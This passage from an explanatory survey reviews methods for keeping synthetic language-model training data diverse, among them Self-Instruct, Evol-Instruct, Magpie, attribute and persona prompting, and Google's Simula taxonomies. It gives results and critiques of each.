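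The recommendation to use more teachers is sensible, but the comparison does not isolate the number of teachers. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they contain written reasoning, and the two versions had different starting points. Both versions still ended at about the same level.

Olmo 3's developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and these versions kept 93% of its diversity on average. None of the reinforcement learning here had a KL penalty, so the formula above can't explain what happened in those stages. It does apply to preference training, where the developers used direct preference optimisation, which fits a model of exactly that form. Skipping the earlier stages reduced accuracy, though, and the versions trained directly from the base model solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

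Some of the lost diversity was variety among incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions and 57% to 64% on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a programming test. Most of the loss on HumanEval is therefore an improvement for a developer who wants correct code.

The loss is also easy to miss with scores based on wording. On creative writing, Think's wording became more varied after training, with n-gram diversity rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories became more similar, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

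### Is the narrowness already in the base model?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn their favoured answers in pretraining, and that tuning only reveals them. They tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics (time and doubt, for example). The metaphors taught only the format "X is a Y", yet the tuned model clearly favoured one image for four of the five topics.

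The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When it used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of new responses. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. A single copy of a deliberately odd metaphor had no effect. After training on "time is a sandwich", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its responses, and it started using the sandwich image only after five to seven copies.

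Base models, which have had no tuning, also converged when given an opening that sounds like an assistant. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, Llama's answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of the answers compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of the answers from Olmo 3's base model compared time to a thief.

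These results don't necessarily conflict with those from the Olmo stages, because the two studies addressed different questions. Karouzos and colleagues compare a base model with its tuned versions under standard prompts and find a large drop. Fortier and colleagues show that a few words in the prompt can cause a similar drop, so at least some of the narrowness was already in the model. They don't show that tuning data is unimportant, because they added single examples to a small dataset. Springer and colleagues changed the topics of whole datasets, Skobelev and colleagues used thousands of survey answers, and in both cases the model's output followed the data.

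Most plausibly, a base model has many possible habits, an assistant-like context selects a few of them, and a large or repetitive tuning set can strengthen or replace them. The pretraining explanation is also incomplete, since Fortier and colleagues found that an image's frequency in the pretraining text does not by itself predict which image the model will favor.

### Raising the temperature

A developer who can't retrain the generator can change how it samples, usually by adjusting the temperature, T. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If "river" has a probability of 80% and "thief" 20%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%.

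Raising the temperature also makes bad tokens more likely. At the same temperature, a nonsense word that was 8,000 times less likely than "river" becomes only about 90 times less likely, and the model has hundreds of chances to pick a bad token in a long text. Min-p sampling reduces this risk by discarding tokens whose probability is too far below that of the most likely token.

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p with a temperature of 2. The share of cases with similarity above 0.8 fell from 79% at ordinary settings to 61%, but 81% were still above 0.7. In the story experiments by Springer and colleagues, raising the temperature made ordinary tuned models write worse stories and, past a certain point, no longer made the stories more varied. Temperature may hardly matter for training data. Zhu and colleagues found that changing it for an instruction-tuned generator made no meaningful difference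 to the student model.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed alongside their work on raters, prompts the model for several answers and a probability for each. The most typical response to a request for one metaphor about time is a river. Repeating the river five times would be a strange response to a request for five metaphors, so the model has to include other ideas. The model generates the probabilities as text, and they may not match how often it would actually give each answer.

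The simpler version of this request, without the probabilities, brings a real but partial gain. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several examples in one response, the average similarity fell from 0.427 to 0.347 for arithmetic problems and from 0.574 to 0.363 for emails. The benefit to students was uneven:

| Student's test | Trained on separate GPT-4o responses | Trained on several examples per response |
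|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (HotpotQA) | 40% | 50% |
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 22% | 25% |
| Medical research questions (PubMedQA) | 71% | 67% |
| Predicting a program's output | 23% | 21% |

The HotpotQA and PubMedQA tests had only 100 questions each, so a drop of four points could easily be due to chance. Still, greater diversity did not guarantee a better student model.

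Springer and colleagues also found that asking for several stories together increased diversity, but tuned models remained less diverse than their base models. The method also needs a capable generator. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o because Llama models often lost track of the task. Separate lists can still overlap.

### Drafting with a base model

In *BARE*, the pipeline from the first section, a base model writes drafts and a tuned model corrects them, so the tuned model's habits don't affect the choice of content. Correction left the distribution of similarities almost unchanged, so the drafts kept their diversity.

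Zhu and colleagues tested how much the drafts contribute by changing only the model that writes them and keeping the correction step the same. Replacing the base model with a tuned Llama model lowered the student's GSM8K accuracy from 29.8% to 25.4%. When GPT-4o did the correcting, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 30.8%.

The drafts' main weakness is quality. When GPT-4o was used to pick out generated examples from real ones, it missed 44% of the base model's uncorrected arithmetic problems and 51% of the tuned model's. Correction raised the base model's figure to 54%, so by this measure the finished problems were no worse than the tuned model's. But correction does not always work. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, students trained on *BARE* data did slightly worse on HotpotQA and on predicting program output than students trained on the tuned model's data. They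 were no longer worse when GPT-4o was used for the correction step.

On the programming task, the base model was less varied than the tuned model. It copied phrases from the example prompts, and its outputs were more similar to each other on average (0.468 against 0.389). The base model's advantage also depends on having few real examples. With about 100 real problems instead of three, the tuned model's data was just as useful.

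### Conditioning on annotations

Springer and colleagues address the problem during training. Their method separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it well, and protects that choice from instruction tuning.

In pretraining, short tags precede each passage and describe its topic, setting, people and so on. The model learns to write plausible tags and then text that fits them. Instruction tuning uses the same format, but the developers exclude the tags from the training objective, so the model learns how to respond given the tags but isn't directly trained on which tags to choose. When the finished model receives a prompt, it first writes tags that are roughly as varied as the pretraining text, then a response that fits them. For a story that had to begin "Once upon a time", one set of tags included Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, while the ordinary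 model wrote about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean.

For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of story attributes such as genre and location was 8.56 in the base model, 6.88 after ordinary tuning and 8.30 with the tags. The loss of diversity with the tags was about a sixth as large as the loss after ordinary tuning.

Tagging appears to reduce quality only slightly. The tagged model solved 36.4% of GSM8K problems, against 35.4% for the ordinary model, and their averages over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning were almost the same (62.3% and 62.4%). Those averages make the method look a little better than it is, because the tagged model did worse on seven of the nine tests and came close to a tie only through an eight-point gain on one.

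The larger drawback is that a language model has to annotate the pretraining text, and the tags take up space that would otherwise hold ordinary text. Adding tags only at the tuning stage gave much less benefit. A one-billion-parameter model reached 7.06 that way, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary tuning. So a developer can't get the full benefit by tuning an existing generator. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a model large enough to serve as a good teacher.

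## Growing a set of instructions from a few examples

A generator's output also depends on the examples in its prompt, because a language model tends to continue a list with more items of the same kind. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) uses this tendency in a loop. It shows a model a few tasks written by people, has the model write new ones, and adds those to the pool that supplies the next examples. Many later methods change one part of this loop or try to do without the human examples.

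### The Self-Instruct loop

The generator was the base version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and the student was the same model. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks with their labmates, each with an instruction and one worked example. Of these, 25 were classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels. The loop had four steps:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two generated, and lists them under the request "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3 continues the list from Task 9 to Task 15 at most.
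2. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task or not, with 31 labelled instructions in the prompt as a guide.
3. GPT-3 writes inputs and answers. For most tasks it writes the input first, but for classification tasks it writes the possible labels first and then an input for each label.
4. The program adds an instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7. It also removes instructions that mention images or graphs, and examples that give the same input different answers.

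Writing the label before the input corrects a bias toward one label. When GPT-3 wrote inputs first for a task of detecting grammar errors, it usually produced grammatical sentences, so nearly every example had the same label. Starting from the labels guarantees at least one example of each.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200. Of these, 92% had an instruction that described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable answer, and 54% were valid in every field.

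Training on this data still improved GPT-3. On 119 tasks not in the training data, its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT-001, an OpenAI model trained on human-written examples and private user data, scored 40.8. Much of the increase probably came from learning the format, since untuned GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop at the end of an answer. The gains on these tasks also levelled off after a few hundred instructions.

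Wang and colleagues then wrote a set of 252 more practical instructions and rated the responses themselves. On this set, the gains nearly levelled off after 16,000 generated instructions. Keeping the generated instructions but replacing their answers with those of a better model, InstructGPT-003, added 10 percentage points. By that stage, wrong answers were limiting the student model more than a shortage of instructions was.

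The recipe has worked much less well with small generators. *REFINE-AF* (Roy, Ray and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using the same seeds and the same filter. After training on 15,000 instructions they had generated, the models scored between 6.0 and 6.4 on the 119 tasks, about the same as GPT-3 before any tuning. The scores are so low that differences in training or evaluation may also have contributed.

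Changing the generator did not produce very different instructions either. Roy and colleagues compared each new instruction with the closest one in the GPT-3 set and found an average ROUGE-L similarity of about 0.62. They take this as a sign of quality, but it also suggests that the same seeds lead different models to similar tasks, which is a drawback for a developer who wants variety. Some of the similarity is expected, though, because a short instruction usually shares several words with at least one of 52,000 others.

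### What the word filter misses

For texts of m and n words whose longest shared sequence has L words, ROUGE-L is 2L / (m + n). Suppose the pool already contains "Write a slogan for a smart water bottle":

| New instruction | ROUGE-L | Result at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a tagline for an intelligent hydration vessel | 4/16 = 0.25 | admitted |
| Create a slogan for a new smart water bottle | 14/17 = 0.82 | rejected |
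| Write a safety warning for a smart water bottle | 14/17 = 0.82 | rejected |

As with the problems about Ana's coins, filtering by matching words lets a paraphrase through and blocks a different task. The safety warning and the near-copy of the slogan have the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

The two names for the bottle come from Lingo and Chhajer's *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026). They point out that the names have nearly identical embeddings, so a filter based on embeddings would reject the second one.

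### Rewriting instructions to be harder or rarer

The Self-Instruct loop gives a developer no control over difficulty. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method in which ChatGPT rewrites existing instructions. The rewriting started from Alpaca, 52,000 instructions that Stanford researchers generated from 175 seeds using Self-Instruct.

In each round, a program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for every instruction. Five of them direct a language model to make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding an input such as code or a table. Most of these five limit the rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words, so difficulty rises gradually. The sixth is for writing a new instruction in the same domain that is rarer but about as long and as difficult.

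A critic then removes failed rewrites. ChatGPT judges whether the new instruction really differs from the old one, and simple rules detect other failures, such as a response of under 80 words that contains "sorry" or an instruction that includes the phrase "rewritten prompt". When a rewrite fails, the old instruction goes back into the pool for the next round.

Four rounds of rewriting produced 250,000 instructions. Most of the rewriting makes tasks harder rather than adding new kinds of task. Only one rewriting prompt in six changes the task, so about 48% of the original instructions, or (5/6)⁴, would never receive that prompt in four rounds. The prompt also stays within the original domain, so it can't add domains that Alpaca lacks.

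The researchers trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 70,000 of the instructions. They compared it with Vicuna, which has the same base model but was trained on 70,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. On 218 test instructions, human raters preferred the Evol-Instruct model 12.4 percentage points more often than Vicuna. They preferred ChatGPT overall, but favoured the Evol-Instruct model on the hardest instructions (42.9% against 35.0%). GPT-4, as a judge, favoured ChatGPT on those too. The test shows that the data was useful, but not how much the added variety contributed, because the instructions were also harder.

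### Starting from an empty user turn

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used no seeds in *Magpie*. A chat model receives conversations in a fixed format, with one marker before the user's message and another before the assistant's reply. Xu and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The most likely continuation is something a user might ask, so the model writes an instruction. They then sent that instruction back to the model in the usual format to get a response.

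With two versions of Llama 3, this method produced 4 million instructions and responses for $0.12 to $1.10 per thousand. The variety comes entirely from random sampling. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 made the instructions more varied but slightly worse.

Magpie's empty user turn may also avoid some of the narrowing that instruction tuning causes, because the model is not writing as an assistant in that first step. Fortier and colleagues found that an assistant-like opening was enough to make a base model settle on one metaphor.

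To compare datasets, Xu and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 8B, on each one and had a judge model compare the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. After a correction for answer length, the model trained on 100,000 Self-Instruct examples won 7.2% of the comparisons, and the model trained on 300,000 Magpie examples won 22.0%. A single Llama model had generated both datasets, so a better generating model can't explain the difference. The Magpie dataset was three times as large, but size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because a model trained on 6.5 million examples from another synthetic dataset won only 9.1%.

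The method's weakness is that it reproduces the usual mix of user requests, so a developer who wants a different mix has to specify it. More than half of the instructions from the larger Llama model asked for information, and few required mathematical reasoning. A student trained on these instructions solved 47.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.7% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Xu and colleagues then generated 150,000 instructions about mathematics, code and reasoning, using system prompts that named the domain. With these added, the student solved 63.1%.

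### A looser filter with balanced batches

The Self-Instruct filter discards a larger share of new instructions as the pool grows, because each one is more likely to resemble an instruction already there. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) report in *SEDI-Instruct* that a developer has to generate about 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000. They raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85, which reduced the discarded share to roughly 20%. In the water bottle example, the higher threshold would let in the safety warning, but also the near-copy of the slogan.

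To limit the harm from such repeats, Kim and colleagues balanced the batches, the small groups of examples that a model processes between updates to its parameters. They sorted the instructions into 16 clusters by similarity and built each batch by taking one instruction from each cluster. This spreads the repeats out over training but doesn't remove them from the dataset or add missing topics.

They also replaced seeds while the student was training. They removed a seed if the filter rejected too many of the instructions that seed had helped generate. They took its replacement from a batch with an unusually large gradient, meaning that the batch strongly affected the student's parameters.

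The new pipeline needed 36% fewer calls to the generator to produce 10,000 accepted instructions. Kim and colleagues also report that accuracy improved by 5.2%, but the average score over four benchmarks rose only from 46.1 to 46.9. The 5.2% figure matches the average of the four relative gains, and most of it comes from one benchmark, where the win rate rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. It is safer to conclude that the method saved money without making the student model worse.

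### Repetition across separate requests

All these methods send the generator thousands of separate requests, and each request starts with no record of the earlier outputs. Lingo and Chhajer measured the resulting repetition by asking GPT-5-mini for five ideas at a time, 200 times. The share of ideas from the last 50 batches that were near-duplicates of ideas from the first 50 (cosine similarity above 0.85) was 4% for sustainable packaging, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions in biology and computer science.

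The progressive loss of diversity that Lingo and Chhajer describe occurs even though the generator draws from the same distribution every time. A new idea is more likely to repeat an old one when there are more old ones. Even a generator with 1,000 equally likely ideas would produce only about 632 different ones in 1,000 independent draws. Real generators produce some ideas much more often than others, so they repeat themselves sooner.

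Dynamic Context Evolution has three parts. The first is a predictability filter adapted from Verbalized Sampling. For each idea, the generator also estimates how likely another model would be to produce it, and the program discards ideas rated 0.10 or higher. "Smart water bottle" got 0.45, while a shipping container made of compressed farm waste that decomposes into fertiliser got 0.03.

The second part is a memory. The program stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects any new idea whose similarity to a stored one is above 0.85.

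The third part changes the prompt for every batch. The prompt lists the ten most recent ideas, five from the most crowded areas of the embedding space, and the number of ideas in each category so far. It also rotates through four strategies:

- filling the categories with the fewest ideas
- reversing an assumption behind recent ideas, such as that packaging is disposable
- borrowing from an unrelated industry
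- imposing an extreme constraint, such as that the packaging must cost nothing to produce

Lingo and Chhajer tested the parts separately and together on packaging ideas. The cluster counts in this table come from one run of each version, and a cluster is a group of at least five similar ideas:

| Version | Late ideas that repeat early ones | Clusters after 200 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated prompting | 5.6% | 2 |
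| Predictability filter only | 3.2% | 14 |
| Memory only | 0% | 9 |
| Changing prompts only | 2.8% | 17 |
| Predictability filter and memory | 0% | 2 |
| Changing prompts and memory | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 0% | 18 |

(The repetition figures are averages over two or three runs for plain prompting, the predictability filter with and without memory, and the full method.)

The zeros are less impressive than they look because every version with a memory must score zero. The memory rejects any idea with a similarity above 0.85 to a stored one, and the repetition score counts ideas above the same threshold. With a different embedding model, plain prompting had a repetition rate of only 0.8%, although a similarity of 0.85 may not mean the same thing in that model.

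The cluster counts suggest that changing the prompts helps, but they are unstable. Over three runs, plain prompting produced 2, 14 and 17 clusters, while the full method produced 18, 18 and 17. When only three ideas were enough to form a cluster, plain prompting averaged more clusters than the full method (32.7 against 19.7). Lingo and Chhajer also measured how much of the first batch's novelty remained in the last batch. The full method scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

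The share of ideas that the memory rejected as duplicates is better evidence for changing the prompts. With the other two parts in place, changing the prompts reduced this share from 15.5% to 8.1% for exam questions. With a different generator, Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 30.1% to 11.0% for packaging ideas. Because the generator proposed fewer duplicates, the same number of requests yielded more usable data.

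The table gives little reason to keep the predictability filter, since memory and changing prompts did just as well without it. The generator's probability estimates were also almost unrelated to how typical an idea was, as measured by its distance from the average embedding (a correlation of −0.065). In the full method, the program discarded 50 of the 1,000 ideas, all because of the memory, so the 0.10 cut-off seems to have removed nothing. The prompt had already asked for ideas with a probability below 0.10, and the generator labelled its ideas as below that threshold.

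Filling underused categories was the least productive of the four strategies. The generator made up its own category names and used 707 of them for 950 ideas, so almost every category looked underused. Writing a fixed list of categories before generation starts would avoid this problem.

### Inventing a dataset with no seeds

Many developers have no examples, only a description of the data they want. Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Invent a Dataset* with eight requests, including ones for medical questions and answers, legal advice, and used-car advertisements in Serbian. They prompted five large models for datasets of 200 to 20,000 examples and compared the results with the output of a system that their own company, Adaption, offers as a product.

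Requesting one example at a time produced very little diversity. On the medical request, every model tested this way scored 0.03 or less on an embedding-based measure of how distinguishable the examples are from one another. Requesting batches of 100 generally worked better, and requesting as many examples as would fit in one response worked best. Zhu and colleagues also found gains from asking for several examples at once.

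Even with the largest batches, between 6% and 19% of the prompts in random samples of 2,000 from each dataset were exact duplicates, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro the worst. These figures understate the repetition in the datasets of 20,000, because a sample of 2,000 has only about a 1% chance of including both copies of a prompt that occurs twice. Some prompts must therefore have occurred many times.

As the set grew from 2,000 to 20,000 examples, diversity fell by 15% for Claude Opus 5, 8% for GLM-5.3 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and hardly changed for DeepSeek. Requirements about format or tone reduced diversity further, by 15% to 22% for the five models.

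Adaption's system produced no exact duplicates, and its diversity rose by 7% over the same range. At 5,000 examples, its diversity score was 19% above that of the next best generator, and a judge model also rated its quality highest. But the other models had only plain prompts, without a memory or a filter, and removing exact duplicates takes a few lines of code. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that plain prompting works badly at this scale than that Adaption's system is better than a well-built pipeline.

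Singh and colleagues also tuned three models on the medical datasets and had a judge rank the answers to new questions. The version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on Adaption's data came first on 54% of questions, the untuned version on 25%, and the version trained on data from Claude Opus 5 on 9%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the untuned version came first most often, on 44% of questions, compared with 38% for the version trained on Adaption's data.

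Adaption's system did worse on relevance, which measures how well the examples match the request. It scored 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 8.7 for GLM-5.3, so some of its extra diversity may come from examples that the developer didn't ask for.

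## Listing what the data should cover before generating it

A developer can list the categories before generating any data, instead of letting the generator invent them as Lingo and Chhajer did. The list gives the properties that should vary and the values each can take. For each request, a program randomly picks a combination of values, and the generator writes an example to fit. These random picks supply much of the variety, and they aren't skewed toward subjects the generator overuses, such as lighthouses.

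### Attributes

In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) tried this on text classification, where the student learns to sort texts by topic. With a plain prompt, they told ChatGPT to write a New York Times article on a given topic. Their longer prompt, AttrPrompt, also specified a subtopic, location, style and length.

Yu and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write the lists. They asked it which properties matter for a news article, chose the useful ones themselves, and then asked it for possible values. They also had ChatGPT compare each subtopic with the five most similar topics to find overlaps. For example, they removed the subtopic of how tariffs affect manufacturers because an article on it could belong under either "economy" or "international business". The final lists of ten subtopics, six locations, five styles and two lengths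 gave 600 combinations for each news topic.

An estimated 68% of the articles generated with the plain prompt were about North America and 0.7% were about Africa. All three of its sample articles on the federal budget open in Washington, while the AttrPrompt samples are about Germany, Mexico and Japan.

The students were small BERT classifiers, trained on equally large datasets of each kind:

| Texts | Similarity within a topic, plain prompt | Similarity within a topic, AttrPrompt | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, AttrPrompt | Accuracy, real data |
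|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.62 | 0.48 | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| Reddit posts | 0.82 | 0.47 | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% |
| StackExchange questions | 0.80 | 0.38 | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% |

This improvement may not show up in the average similarity over a whole dataset. For news, that average rose from 0.135 to 0.182 because articles on different topics became more alike, perhaps because they now shared the same few locations and styles. A developer who looked only at that number would have chosen the worse dataset.

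The gain seems to come from varying the attributes, not from any particular value. When Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute and varied the others, accuracy usually fell. When they fixed every attribute at the value that had done best on its own, the student did significantly worse than with random values. AttrPrompt matched the plain prompt's accuracy with only 5% of the query budget. In *Privasis* (2026), a dataset of invented private records, removing the record type and format from the prompts made the records much more alike in meaning.

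An even spread may not be realistic, though. Real New York Times articles also concentrate on North America, so giving each continent an equal share is the developer's choice.

### Personas

A persona is a short description of a person, such as a bus driver who keeps bees. Asking a model for a word problem that this person might write gives it a setting it would rarely choose by itself, and there is almost no limit to the number of personas. Tencent AI Lab's Persona Hub has a billion personas derived from web data. According to *Polypersona* (2025), which builds on this collection, Tencent's researchers see personas as carriers of the world's knowledge and use them to generate math and logic problems, instructions, game characters and informative texts. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists a public release of 200,000 personas, or 0.02% of the total.

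A billion personas don't guarantee a billion different problems. A beekeeper's problem may be about hives and a nurse's about bandages, but both may still be solved by calculating 12 − 3. *DeepPersona* (2025) also criticises synthetic personas as shallow and simplistic.

Making the details of a persona fit together is harder, because age, education, job and income depend on one another. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that existing large datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct realistic whole people. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) partly addresses this by drawing the basic attributes together from census data, so that each combination is about as common as it is in the population, and having a language model add the rest. However, people who are rare in the population are then also rare among the personas. *Persona Generators* (2026) instead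 optimises a set of personas to span the full range of opinions, which suits a developer who wants to test a system on unusual users.

### Growing trees of categories

*VOYAGER* (2025) argues that naming topics in prompts doesn't scale and takes a lot of expertise. Simula, which Davidson and colleagues built at Google, addresses this by having a model write the list of topics as a set of trees.

The developer describes the data they want, such as "stories about cats". A model proposes factors that could vary, such as the type of cat, the story format and the audience. A person or a model then accepts or rejects each factor. The model expands each accepted factor into a taxonomy, a tree whose branches become more specific at each level (domestic, shorthair, British shorthair).

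The tree grows one level at a time. For each node, the model lists the subcategories several separate times, which brings in rarer ones. The same model, prompted as a critic, then adds, removes, merges or edits entries. Next, the model writes a plan for the following level so that all branches become specific at the same rate. Early omissions do the most damage, since a tree whose first level lacks big wild cats, for example, will probably never include a lion.

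The model also decides which trees to sample together and how often. A strategy for children's content, for instance, uses only topics and formats suitable for children. The system then draws a node from each tree, perhaps "house cat", "poem" and "travel enthusiast", and the model turns them into a prompt for a haiku about a house cat's adventure. Davidson and colleagues call this a meta prompt. The model makes a chosen fraction of the meta prompts more complex, and the generator writes the examples. Finally, the critic checks whether the text is a haiku, is about a house cat and includes an adventure.

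### A budget of 100 or 800 examples

In the first section's example of 200 possible combinations, 100 examples could cover at most half. Independent random draws would not reach even that, because some combinations would come up twice. With V equally likely combinations and N draws, the expected number of different combinations is:

V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^N]

If a program picks at random from 200 combinations 100 times, with repeats allowed, it will cover about 79 different combinations on average. To reach 100, it has to shuffle the combinations and use each at most once. That still leaves out half of them, so the developer has to decide which half to omit, or move up a level in the category trees and cover fewer, broader categories.

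With 800 examples, independent draws would cover about 196 of the 200 combinations, and a shuffled list would cover all of them. To keep the four examples of each combination from being alike, Simula has the model write several meta prompts in one response and keeps as many as it needs. This works less well when each combination needs very many examples. The system can then show the model its earlier meta prompts and ask for a different one.

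### How complete the trees are

Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's trees with six taxonomies written by experts. They measured completeness, the share of the experts' valid categories that have an equivalent in the model's tree. In the one-shot version, the model expanded the tree without the repeated proposals or the critic.

| Subject | Simula | One-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | 0.99 | 0.78 |
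| Minerals | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Animal phyla and classes | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| *Average of these three grounded subjects* | *0.74* | *0.52* |
| Risks of language models | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Harmful online content | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| *Average of these three conceptual subjects* | *0.78* | *0.50* |

The extra steps helped in every case, but the average for grounded subjects depends heavily on the periodic table, which any large model can reproduce accurately. The animal tree lacked more than half of the experts' categories. In the mineral tree, about two-thirds of the nodes were redundant or wrong.

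On the conceptual subjects, Simula also proposed valid categories missing from the experts' taxonomies, almost as many as those taxonomies contained in total. However, a model from the same family as the generator judged which categories were valid, so it may have accepted too many.

Developers can also use the trees to measure diversity. A model assigns each example in a dataset to the closest node, and taxonomic coverage is the share of nodes at each level with at least one example. Unlike an embedding distance, this score shows the developer which categories to request next. In samples of 1,000 examples, real datasets almost always covered fewer nodes than Simula's did, even when the real data had higher embedding diversity. But the comparison is partly circular, because the same trees guided the generation of the synthetic data, and the score doesn't count variety in the real data that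 the trees leave out.

### What the students learned

Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the data, up to 512,000 examples for each of five subjects, and the student was Gemma 3 with four billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues compared several versions of the system:

- The baseline used only the top level of each tree.
- The global version used every level.
- The local version used the top level, but added meta prompts and made half of them more complex.
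- Two further versions combined global and local diversification, one without the critic and one with it.

Using every level of the trees was essential for raising the average embedding distance over the whole dataset. Meta prompts raised the distance between each example and its ten nearest neighbours. The two effects were generally additive.

For student models too, accuracy improved on all the datasets and at all sizes only when global and local diversification were used together. On multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, the benefit of local diversification alone levelled off early. On law exam questions, global diversification alone did no better than the baseline.

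How far a student model could improve depended on its teacher. In matching software vulnerabilities to types of weakness, the student's accuracy rose from 40% to 65%, close to the teacher's 70%, and levelled off at about 128,000 examples. On GSM8K, where the teacher scored 88%, the student reached 75% and was still improving.

These results support planning, but they don't isolate the effect of diversity, because the local version also made the data harder. The full system also uses up to five times as many model calls per example as the baseline, so a developer could generate a baseline dataset up to five times as large for the same budget. Davidson and colleagues reply that training costs far more than generation, so a smaller and better dataset is cheaper overall. The full system also did best on the cyber threat questions when a Qwen model generated the data, but the experiments used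 only one student model.

The critic rejected very different shares of the data:

| Subject | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Cyber threat questions | 2% |
| Mathematics, computing and physics questions (Global MMLU) | 3% |
| Software weaknesses | 9% |
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 9% |
| Law exam questions (LEXam) | 61% |

Adding the critic never reduced the student's accuracy, but the researchers highlight a significant improvement only on Global MMLU, where the critic rejected just 3% of the examples. The critic also hardly changed the diversity scores. The rejection rate for law was probably high because the teacher, Gemini, was weak in that subject, answering only 57% of the real exam questions correctly.

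Many of the rejections were mistakes. In a separate test on English questions with known answers, 13 of the 14 elementary-level answers that the critic rejected were correct, as were 24 of 46 at high-school level and 16 of 24 at college level. At every level, the answers it accepted were still more accurate than those it rejected. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the critic also tended to reject the harder ones, so filtering can make a dataset easier.

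To study difficulty separately from topic, Davidson and colleagues had a model compare examples in small batches and converted the results into chess-style ratings. They then trained students on the easiest or the hardest 40% of the examples within each node. With 64,000 arithmetic examples, the hard set gave a 10% gain in accuracy over the easy set. For law, only the easy set became more useful as it grew, probably because the teacher got more of the hard questions wrong and the student learned its errors.

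Google also uses Simula in production. *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world* (Davidson and Harkous, 2026) reports that it is the main source of synthetic data for Gemini's safety classifiers and contributed to several specialised Gemma models, including ones for medicine and for calling software functions. Davidson and Harkous also report that it contributed to scam detection for Android calls and spam filtering in Google Messages. They give no results for these products, so their account is evidence that a large developer finds this kind of planning practical, but not of how much it helps.

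### Where plans fail

A plan leaves out anything its author didn't think of. *Beyond Mode Collapse* raises this objection to handwritten lists of personas and scenarios, and the gaps in Simula's animal tree show that model-written plans have the same problem.

An alternative to making a list is to choose each new example for what it adds to the existing ones. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, did this for models that call software functions, such as one that looks up a share price. Because generators tend to fill in common values, like Apple's ticker symbol or US dollars, the researchers had a model propose several values at a time and kept those that most increased a diversity score. After training on about 1,800 of their examples, a Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 85.2% on a standard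 test of function calling, compared with 77.8% and 77.1% after training on equally large samples of two existing datasets. Diversity may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also chose harder decoy functions.

A second problem is that values drawn independently may not make sense together. One of the AttrPrompt articles reports on the "federal budget" in Tokyo, although Japan has no federal government. This can also happen without a list. When Greenstein and colleagues diversified the values in every call of a multi-step request, implausible combinations became too frequent, so they settled on diversifying one call and having a model fill in the others to match.

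Ruling out bad combinations of attributes makes it harder to meet the plan's quotas. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) plans sets of test questions for document search, with separate quotas for attributes such as failure type and difficulty. This keeps the plan small, but the documents don't support every combination the quotas might need, so the finished set can fall short of them.

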